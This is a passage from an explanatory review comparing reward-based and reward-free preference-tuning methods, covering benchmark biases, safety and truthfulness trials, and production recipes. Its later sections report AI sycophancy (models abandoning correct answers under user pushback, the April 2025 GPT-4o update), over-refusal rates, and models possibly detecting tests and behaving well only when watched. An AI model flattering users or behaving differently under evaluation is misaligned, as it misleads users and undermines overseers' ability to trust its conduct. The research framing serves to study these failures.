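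If PPO and DPO learn from the same labels and are scored by the same judge, and that judge is related to the labeller, both scores will be too high. The ranking changes only if one method fits the labeller's preferences more closely. PPO with a strong reward model might do so because it optimises harder, but none of these experiments measured the difference. Comparing models trained with different labellers is much less reliable, since one may win simply because its labeller is related to the judge.

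### Reward models behind reward-free scores

SimPO has one of the simplest losses among the reward-free methods. Write a(y) for the average log-probability per token that the policy gives an answer. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β × a(y_c) − β × a(y_r) − γ)

where γ is a target margin between the two answers. The formula contains neither a reward model nor a reference model. But in the experiments behind SimPO's best leaderboard scores, a reward model labelled the data.

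Meng and colleagues used two kinds of set-up. In the "Base" set-ups, they fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves and used the existing UltraFeedback pairs. In the "Instruct" set-ups, they started from a released assistant, had it write five answers to each prompt, and used a reward model called PairRM to pick the best and worst. They later repeated the Llama 3 experiment with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. GSM8K, in the last column, is a test of school mathematics.

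| Method and labeller | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before tuning | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO, PairRM | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 | 49.8 |
| SimPO, PairRM | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 50.7 |
| DPO, ArmoRM | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 | 54.5 |
| SimPO, ArmoRM | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 | 55.7 |

Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM, the better reward model, raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 7.9 points for DPO and 9.0 for SimPO. Switching from DPO to SimPO raised it by only 4.4 points with PairRM and 5.5 with ArmoRM. DPO with ArmoRM beat SimPO with PairRM on every measure in the table.

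With ArmoRM, the two methods had identical uncorrected win rates on AlpacaEval. SimPO led only after the length correction, which favored its answers because they were about 11% shorter. Someone who considers the correction too strong would call the result a tie.

The choice of dataset also affected SimPO's advantage over DPO. In one Base set-up, where the chosen UltraFeedback answers tended to be longer than the rejected ones, adding SimPO's length averaging to DPO raised DPO's AlpacaEval score from 15.1 to 21.0, almost equal to SimPO's 21.5. In the matching Instruct set-up, where chosen and rejected answers were about the same length, the same change lowered DPO's score from 26.8 to 21.7.

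SimPO's highest-scoring model started from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and also used ArmoRM's labels. Tuning raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 51.1 to 72.4, compared with 55.0 for an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, it moved from 36th to 25th place in September 2024, ahead of every other model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Human voters therefore also preferred the tuned model, but 25th place is a more modest result than its 17-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

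These used reward-free losses on fresh answers from the starting model, labelled by a reward model. A leaderboard that lists them only as SimPO or DPO credits the reward-free family with the reward model's contribution. Looking only at chat benchmarks also misses a drop in mathematics scores. Every tuned model in the table scored at least 13 points lower on GSM8K than the model it started from.

### Which version gets reported

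A training run produces many saved versions of a model, called checkpoints. If researchers pick the checkpoint that scores best on a benchmark and report that same score, it will be too high on average, for the same reason that private testing inflates scores on Arena.

Reporting only the highest grade favors the method with more checkpoints or settings to choose from. If a run saves 20 equally good checkpoints and chance moves each one's MT-Bench grade by about 0.1, the highest grade will be about 0.19 too high on average. With 100 checkpoints, it will be about 0.25 too high.

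Wang and colleagues used MT-Bench to help choose checkpoints in the second NVIDIA trial and also reported it as one of their three main results. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps for DPO, every five for REINFORCE and every two for PPO. PPO also had by far the most settings, so it had the most chances to score well by luck, but it only tied with the best version of DPO on MT-Bench. They don't mention using AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard to choose checkpoints. But the judges for all three benchmarks were versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so picking a checkpoint that scores well on MT-Bench may raise the other scores too. REINFORCE's 26-point lead over PPO on Arena-Hard is far too large for this kind of luck to explain.

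The same team chose reward-model checkpoints by their RewardBench scores. It also combined two of its reward models using an adjustable factor. It tested 10 values of that factor and then 19 more in finer steps, apparently on RewardBench as well. This search raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1, which moved the team's model from just behind Skywork's best, at 93.8, to first place among more than 140 reward models.

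Meng and colleagues tuned every method and reported its best performance, but their published search ranges allow 48 hyperparameter combinations for SimPO and only 12 for DPO. SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval in the four main settings, so the larger search probably explains only a small part of the gap.

Choosing a checkpoint on problems outside the final test avoids inflating its score. Xu and colleagues did this for PPO, keeping the checkpoint that performed best on separate validation problems. For DPO, they describe training for a fixed number of passes instead. This difference helped PPO, because early stopping protects a method from collapsing late in training, and ordinary DPO collapsed on programming.

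### Model size, task and random seed

Even a well-controlled comparison can give a different ranking when the model size changes. Xiaoyi Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* tests this by running every method in one codebase, OXRL, with the same model loading, data handling and evaluation. Li did about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using problems from GSM8K. SFT used worked solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of the models' own answers. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, learned online from new attempts.

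The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved. Most columns use strict scoring, which requires the answer to be in the expected format. The last column uses flexible scoring, which also finds answers in other formats.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
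| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

Among the methods in the table, SimPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. SFT went from the best offline method to the worst. A team that picked its method using a small model would have chosen poorly for the large one, at least under strict scoring.

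Much of SimPO's rise came from formatting. With flexible scoring at 7 billion parameters, DPO leads and SimPO falls to fourth of five. SFT is still last, so its reversal does not depend on the scoring rule. The rule matters even more at 3 billion parameters, where the starting model got 62.9% with flexible scoring but only 10.7% with strict scoring. SFT raised the strict score but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%, so whether training appears to have helped depends on the rule.

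The study does not show which family is better at 7 billion parameters, because Li ran no online method above 1.5 billion. The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of training that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additional ones. LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3 billion parameters, so LoRA probably did not cause the reversal, though Li did not test full training at 7 billion.

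At 1.5 billion parameters, whether the reward-based family beats DPO depends on which version of GRPO represents it. SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, but GSPO reached only 39.6%, well below DPO, and CISPO failed, scoring 5.2%. The ranking also depends on whether it accounts for compute. SGRPO took 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO and 0.23 for SFT. SGRPO gained 26.8 points over the starting model and SFT gained 23.2, so SGRPO used about 12 times as many GPU-hours as SFT to gain 3.6 more points.

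Li also compared DPO with 19 variants on models with 1.5 billion parameters, training each method with five random seeds. A seed fixes the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the data. None of the variants was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

This is weaker evidence that the variants are equivalent than it appears. Testing 19 variants at once requires a strict threshold (p below 0.0026), and DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, so a variant would have needed a lead of roughly six points to pass. The best variant, ORPO, led by 4.1 points, which would be a useful improvement if it were real. Li also reports that 12 of the methods finished with identical training losses on all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the differences in their test scores.

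SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so it needs a larger β than DPO does. To reach the target margin, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected answer's by γ/β. With γ at 0.5 and β at 2.0, this gap is 0.25, which means each token of the chosen answer is on average about 1.3 times as likely as each token of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the gap is 5 and the ratio is about 148. Li's settings therefore required a gap that ordinary text could hardly reach. With the same settings, however, SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters under strict scoring.

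A bug in the training software originally made different seeds use the same data order, so repeated runs gave identical results and looked stable. After fixing it, Li repeated the main offline comparisons at 1.5 billion parameters and found the same ranking. At 3 billion, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%, one above and one below KTO's 15.3%, so comparing a single run of each method could easily have put either method ahead.

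The differences between methods almost disappeared on other tasks. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 apart on the harder MATH. With 5,000 problems, chance alone gives each MATH score a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the ranking there could easily be due to chance. On three tests of general reasoning, the methods' average scores spanned 0.47 points, and all were within 0.3 points of the starting model's. Training on school mathematics had barely changed general reasoning ability, so the methods had little room to differ.

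These tests all have fixed answers, and none measures helpfulness, honesty or safety. The study is good evidence that rankings depend on model size, scoring and task, but it does not show which methods produce better-aligned models.

### The direction of each tilt

Some choices favour a whole family. Others favour whichever method has more attempts, longer answers or a labeller related to the judge.

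| Choice | Evidence | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Running PPO without careful tuning | 18.0% on introductory programming, against 44.4% when tuned | Reward-free methods |
| Skipping SFT | PPO's lead on APPS grows from 2.3 to 13.6 points | Reward-based methods |
| Comparing reward at equal KL | DPO led on film reviews, but online training led in Tang and colleagues' trial | Depends on the task |
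| Sampling at high temperature | PPO's summaries got much worse, DPO's less so | DPO |
| Holding computing cost equal | 16 node-hours for DPO, 82 for PPO with its reward model | Reward-free methods |
| Holding preference labels equal | PPO can also learn from unlimited new answers | Reward-based methods |
| Grading with the training reward model | The policy has already trained to raise that score | Reward-based methods and online DPO |
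| Using a judge related to the labeller | Leakage of 5.2% with DPO | Models with that labeller; effect on the families unknown |
| Calling a method reward-free when a reward model labels its pairs | A better labeller added 9.0 points to SimPO's score | Reward-free methods |
| Choosing checkpoints on a reported benchmark | PPO had the most checkpoints and settings in NVIDIA's second trial | The method with the most candidates |
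| Leaving answer length uncorrected | DPO tied with SimPO until the correction | Methods that write longer answers |
| Testing only small models | SFT fell from best offline method to worst between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | Depends on the size |
| Requiring a strict answer format | SimPO was first with strict scoring and fourth with flexible scoring | Methods that learn the format |

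## How do the families compare on safety, truthfulness and conduct measured directly?

Most of the scores so far measure which answer a judge prefers or how many problems a model solves. A few trials instead count how often a tuned model helps with something dangerous, gets a fact wrong or drops a correct answer because the user objects. PPO and DPO score similarly on safety when the DPO data suit the model. The evidence on truthfulness slightly favours DPO. Each family has a well-documented failure on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but none of the trials described here compares the two directly.

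### How DPO's data change its safety

Xu and colleagues tested safety with SafeRLHF, a set of more than 30,000 expert comparisons between two answers to a question. The experts recorded which answer was more helpful and which was safer, and marked each as safe or unsafe. Xu and colleagues combined these labels into one preference per pair, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

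Training started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that had been fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Two models from the SafeRLHF project, which played no part in the training, graded the answers. One scores helpfulness, reported here relative to Beaver, the project's own assistant. The other scores harm and classifies each answer as safe or unsafe.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harm (lower is better) | Safe answers |
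|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| PPO | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after extra SFT on safe answers | +4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe answers | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| … and without pairs of two unsafe answers | +2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| … and without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
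| Iterated DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| Iterated DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |

On the original SafeRLHF data, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. The starting model, Alpaca, had not learned to write answers like those in SafeRLHF, and an extra round of SFT on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's rate by 16 points. Removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe added another nine, perhaps because those pairs teach DPO to favour one unsafe answer over another. Removing the pairs with two safe answers as well brought the rate to 95.8%. Together, these changes to the starting model and the data closed about 40 of the 44 points between DPO and PPO without changing the loss function.

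The last removal, of pairs with two safe answers, lowered DPO's helpfulness score from +2.46 to −2.86. Only those pairs had been labeled by helpfulness, so DPO had no helpfulness labels left to learn from. Xu and colleagues used this version to represent DPO in their main comparison. When PPO also had the extra SFT, it scored 7.3 points higher on helpfulness than this version, but only 2.0 points higher than the version before that removal. The earlier version still gave unsafe answers about a fifth of the time, so no offline DPO model in the trial was both safe and helpful.

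Iterated DPO started from the model with extra SFT and reached 99.7% on safety after two rounds. Helpfulness stayed near −3, slightly below the Alpaca model's starting score. A flat refusal counts as a safe answer, so frequent refusals could explain both the high safety and the low helpfulness. With the original Llama in place of Llama 2, iterated DPO scored higher than PPO on safety (100% to 98.6%), and PPO was again more helpful.

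PPO needed none of this preparation, which helps a developer who cannot tell in advance whether the data suit the model. The only version of DPO that matched PPO on safety also relied on a reward model.

Gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little here, because the graders are learned models that make mistakes. The graders also come from the project that supplied the training labels, so they may share the labels' systematic errors.

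### Five qualities and no overall winner

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, scored safety alongside factuality, conciseness, proactivity and diversity. They tuned the first-generation LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. The training data mixed about 9,700 general instructions with about 10,800 safety examples, each pairing a safe answer with an unsafe one. Xu and colleagues had already filtered the safety pairs, so DPO had suitable safety data from the outset, and it could learn about helpfulness from the general instructions.

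A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged each answer against a reference answer, one quality at a time. The table shows the results, in per cent, on prompts from outside the training datasets. The two columns on harmful requests give the share that the model answered instead of refusing. The factuality and conciseness columns give the share of AlpacaEval answers that were at least as good as the reference. Proactivity measures whether a model that refuses a harmful request also explains the danger or offers a safe alternative.

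| Method | Harmful requests answered, BeaverTails | Harmful requests answered, DataAdvisor | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.1 | 91.3 | 60.5 | 48.7 | 9.9 |
| PPO | 17.9 | 2.0 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 46.1 |
| DPO | 11.0 | 2.4 | 66.2 | 25.6 | 63.2 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.3 | 66.9 | 31.9 | 36.8 |
| ORPO | 41.6 | 45.8 | 62.1 | 44.1 | 22.7 |

DPO was safer than PPO on BeaverTails by about seven points, more than chance would explain with 700 prompts. On DataAdvisor, they differed by only four prompts in a thousand. The reward-free methods differed much more from one another, with ORPO answering nearly four times as many harmful BeaverTails requests as DPO. Knowing that a method is reward-free is therefore little help in predicting how safe the tuned model will be.

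Selecting answers with PPO's reward model did not make them as safe as training with PPO did. When Janiak and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, the chosen answers still complied with 45.3% of the harmful requests in BeaverTails and 73.9% of those in DataAdvisor.

DPO and PPO both rarely refused harmless requests. At the sampling temperature used in the table, DPO wrongly refused 2.2% of AlpacaEval requests and PPO 5.2%. These requests are ordinary, though, and harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a harder test. The researchers also kept PPO's KL divergence below 6 because false refusals rose steeply beyond that point, so a PPO run without that limit could have wrongly refused many more requests.

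The methods differed least on diversity, with all of them scoring close together on a combined measure of how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied. On the component that compares the answers' meanings, tuned models other than ORPO were generally less varied than the SFT model.

DPO and KTO led on factuality, but that result depends partly on the judge's instructions and on Janiak and colleagues' definition of factuality, which includes completeness as well as accuracy. DPO and KTO also wrote the least concise answers, which may have scored well partly because they covered more. For summaries of Reddit posts, a separate classifier checked only for claims that the original text did not support. It passed 81.2% of DPO's summaries and 80.5% each of PPO's and KTO's, so the lead almost disappeared.

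(Two tables in the paper also disagree about PPO at a low sampling temperature. One gives it 58.9% for factuality and 58.4% for conciseness on AlpacaEval, while the other implies 65.7% and 17.1%. The second pair may belong to an older PPO model that the paper describes as long-winded. If it belongs to the new one, PPO was slightly more factual than DPO and also wordier.)

To check the judge, three experts compared answers with references in 1,920 cases. They agreed with the judge 98.4% of the time on whether an answer was harmful, 84.8% on proactivity, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness. The safety columns therefore have the best support. Because there were only two possible verdicts, random guesses would often agree with the experts, so the conciseness column deserves little trust. The experts read answers from larger released models such as Mixtral, not from the tuned LLaMA models,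 which may make different kinds of mistakes.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the trial on Qwen2, leaving out PPO. KTO answered 16.9% of the harmful requests in BeaverTails and DPO answered 42.4%, whereas on LLaMA DPO had answered fewer than KTO. They conclude that no method is best on everything, and the Qwen2 results also show that the safest method on one base model may not be the safest on another.

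The truthfulness result on AlpacaEval agrees with two earlier ones. DPO beat PPO on TruthfulQA with four of Ivison and colleagues' five datasets and in the first NVIDIA trial. Three trials with different data and models give some reason to expect DPO to do a little better than PPO on such tests. DPO may not improve on the starting model, though, since it lowered world knowledge in every SOS-Bench comparison. TruthfulQA and the factuality score also measure only whether an answer is right, not whether a model admits that it does not know.

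Xu et al. and Janiak et al. do not report separate results for jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request or trick a model into dropping its refusals. A model that refuses a plain request may still comply with a disguised one, so the safety rates they report do not show how well the models resist jailbreaks.

### How DPO can teach sycophancy from neutral data

In many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a large Qwen3 model wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. The larger model usually gives better answers, but it also gives in to users far more often than the smaller one.

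*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tracks sycophantic agreement through the training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from asking whether the model was sure to demanding that it admit a mistake. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of correct answers that the model then changed to wrong ones.

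| Training | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| SFT only | about 12% |
| SFT, then DPO on all the pairs | 32% |
| SFT, then DPO on the pairs from the two Qwen3 models | 35% |
| The same, with chosen and rejected answers swapped | 0.6% |

A final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards left the rate roughly where DPO had put it.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain the effect. Suppose model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, and p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities they give to an answer y. Given one answer from each, but not told which is which, the chance that y₁ is the chosen one is

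P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(log(p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)) − log(p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)) as the score. Training that fits the labels therefore rewards whatever C does more often than R, whether or not that behavior is good. The larger Qwen3 model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, so giving in scores about log 22.5, or 3.1. If both models gave in equally often, it would score zero.

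Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 DPO models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

A person reading the data would probably not notice the problem. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 examples, and the model does not wrongly back down in any of them. An LLM judge found that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, so the data appear to discourage sycophancy. The formula explains what the labels reward, but not why the habit carries over to arguments, which are rare in the data.

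Filtering did not help much either. Blank and colleagues used the model's internal activations to find the pairs that pushed it most strongly towards sycophancy, but removing 60,000 of them barely reduced the rate. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports only a slight reduction after removing 30,000 pairs with a more refined version of this approach. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen3 models. Blank and colleagues had to train on random samples of at least 75,000 of those pairs to match the sycophancy of the original DPO model.

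Six other losses that contrast good answers with bad ones, including KTO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Plain SFT on the chosen answers raised it less than half as much as DPO. But DPO alone does not make a model sycophantic. The original DPO stage in Tülu 3, which used answers from a wide pool of models judged by a GPT model, slightly lowered sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen3 models, the sycophancy rate more than doubled. They recommend choosing teacher models with similar levels of sycophancy.

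The experiments included no PPO model, so they do not show that reward-based training would have avoided the problem. A reward model trained on the same pairs would fit the same formula and could learn to reward the same habit. PPO might then spread the habit further, because it trains the policy on new answers, or less far, because the KL penalty limits how much the policy changes. A matched PPO run would settle this for Olmo 3 at modest cost, because its pairs and SFT model are public.

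### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy came from reward-based training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April and that the company began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

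OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

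Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

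The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the sycophancy because it drew partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped to make the model sycophantic, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A user who enjoys a flattering answer gives it a thumbs-up in training and again in testing. The testers who had doubts probably noticed something because they were using a different standard.

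The episode shows that an experienced developer can use reward-based training, check the result with automatic tests and real users, and still release a model that is worse in an important way. It does not show that DPO would have done better, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a reward-free model trained on the same feedback. KTO learns from this kind of rating on single answers and might have picked up the same preference for agreement. One failure is also too little evidence to estimate how often either family fails. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and most developers do not publish what went wrong with their updates.

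OpenAI's explanation is also an early assessment, not the result of an experiment that removed one change at a time. If the explanation is right, it counts against reward-based training but also slightly in its favour, because the main reward signal had restrained sycophancy before the update and a developer can directly raise the weight on such a signal. With offline DPO, the developer would have to find or build different preference pairs, and the Olmo 3 experiments show that harmful pairs can be hard to find.

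Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality could now block a release even when A/B results looked good.

### Conduct when nobody seems to be checking

None of the trials described here compares PPO and DPO on deception, cheating at a task, or behaviour in situations that appear unmonitored. The work on over-optimisation comes closest, but it compares one score with another and does not observe what a model does when it could cheat.

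In a matched trial, researchers would tune copies of one SFT model on the same preferences with each family of methods, then give them tasks with a hidden shortcut and no apparent supervision. The hard part is keeping the models from recognising the tasks as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, so if one tuning method made models better at recognising tests, it could appear to produce more honest models.

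Developers treat models' awareness of being tested as an open problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Its discussion of fixed tests covers whether models can detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

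The misalignment section of that report makes eight claims to support the view that catastrophic harm is unlikely. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training these models received, and direct tests. The argument from the models' own training supports only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". So although Anthropic knows every step of its training, it does not treat the choice of training method as enough to establish how a model will behave.

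METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

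Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report, so they did not test the models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

Ranking tuning methods by this kind of conduct would be even harder. Anthropic and METR assessed whether one developer's models posed low risk, and they had extensive internal evidence. A comparison of PPO and DPO would have to detect a difference between two models that might both be low-risk. METR's main reason for reassurance would not help distinguish them, because two versions of the same base model would have similar capabilities regardless of tuning method.

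## What do deployed systems use, and does that settle the matter?

Direct tests of model behaviour have not settled whether reward-based or reward-free tuning produces better alignment. Another possible source of evidence is which methods the makers of widely used models choose. In 2024 this evidence favoured reward-based methods, because the best-known assistants used them. But many of the recipes developers have published since then are not clearly reward-based or reward-free.

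### Reward models and DPO in one pipeline

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT with SFT and then PPO against a reward model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta instead used only rejection sampling in the early rounds of preference tuning. The model wrote many answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model to imitate it. Meta added PPO in the later rounds.

For Llama 3, Meta kept the reward model but replaced PPO with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cycle that Meta ran six times:

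1. Annotators compare answers from two different models and sometimes edit the better one.
2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The best current model writes 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks one.
4. SFT trains the model on the selected answers and other data, much of it written by models.
5. DPO trains the result on the most recent human comparisons.

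Llama 3's final training step was DPO, but a learned reward model had chosen many of the answers used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before that. The answers compared in DPO came mainly from the best models of the previous rounds, so they were fairly close to what the policy itself would generate. Meta also added 0.2 times the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, which helps prevent DPO from making chosen answers less likely.

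Meta also tried PPO, and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval. It reports this in one sentence, without scores. The finding is consistent with the trial by Ivison and colleagues, in which PPO models seem to have done worse than DPO models on IFEval. GRPO beat DPO on IFEval in Pyatkin and colleagues' trial, but the reward there came from a program that checked the constraints.

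Two of the matched trials, NVIDIA's second and the one by Lanchantin and colleagues, started from Llama 3.1 assistants. If Meta tuned its smaller models the same way as its largest, those trials measured what further training adds to a model that had already gone through DPO.

### Open recipes with a DPO stage

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research group, published a simpler sequence with Tülu 3 in November 2024. Lambert, who worked on it, says the three stages used about a million examples for SFT, a million preference pairs for DPO, and 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The DPO stage made the model much chattier and raised its scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena, while the short final stage improved core skills such as mathematics. Ai2 used the same order for Olmo 3 a year later.

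*Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes an experiment that helps explain why Ai2 kept DPO. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 76.0% on school mathematics. Fine-tuning it on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the score to 70.3%, and answers from a 1-billion-parameter model lowered it to 46.4%. When DPO used the 3-billion model's answers as chosen and the 1-billion model's as rejected, the score rose to 81.5%. Neither small model was better at mathematics than Tülu 3, so the benefit came from the contrast between their answers. Pairs like these are easy to make, but in Olmo 3 the same contrast also passed on the larger teacher's sycophancy.

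DeepSeek took another direction in January 2025 with R1, a model trained mainly to reason. In Lambert's account, the company first used SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then ran GRPO for a long time on problems that a program could check. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected answers, three-quarters of them to reasoning problems. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, with checking programs for reasoning and reward models for general preferences. R1 used learned reward models, but most of its training signal came from the fine-tuning data and the checking programs, and there was no DPO stage.

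### Specialists merged by distillation

By 2026 developers were training reasoning, coding, search and tool use together, and gains in one skill could cause losses in another. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), developers most commonly respond by using reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each domain, then combining the specialists into one model. They usually combine them through multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which the Chinese company Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026.

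In this method a general model, the student, writes an answer. The specialist for that kind of prompt, the teacher, then computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. Each token's advantage is

log(π_teacher / π_student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.10. The student receives feedback on every token, whereas a reward model usually gives one score for the whole answer.

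On-policy distillation is equivalent to the original RLHF objective with a trained specialist, the teacher, supplying the reward, though it uses neither preference pairs nor a reward model. Suppose an answer's reward is β × log(π_teacher / π_ref), which is the reward DPO attributes to the teacher policy. Averaging this reward over the student's answers and subtracting the usual penalty, β × KL(π, π_ref), cancels the reference model. The result is −β × KL(π, π_teacher), which is highest when the student matches the teacher. The student therefore takes on the teacher's preferences, however the teacher learned them.

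The specialists' own rewards have changed too. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi used programs and an LLM judge to check mathematics and code. For helpfulness and safety, an LLM judge graded responses against reference answers and a detailed rubric. After distillation, the student's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 89.3 to 94.1, just above the best teacher's 93.9, but its score on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Xiaomi trained one teacher specifically for safety, but none of the twelve benchmarks in the report's comparison of the student with its teachers measures safety.

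*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialist models trained with GRPO and merged by distillation. DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models that output a single score. For tasks that no program can check, the policy itself grades answers against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores and needs few human annotations. But a policy that grades itself may miss its own errors, and Li, Sun and colleagues found that judge models favour models related to them.

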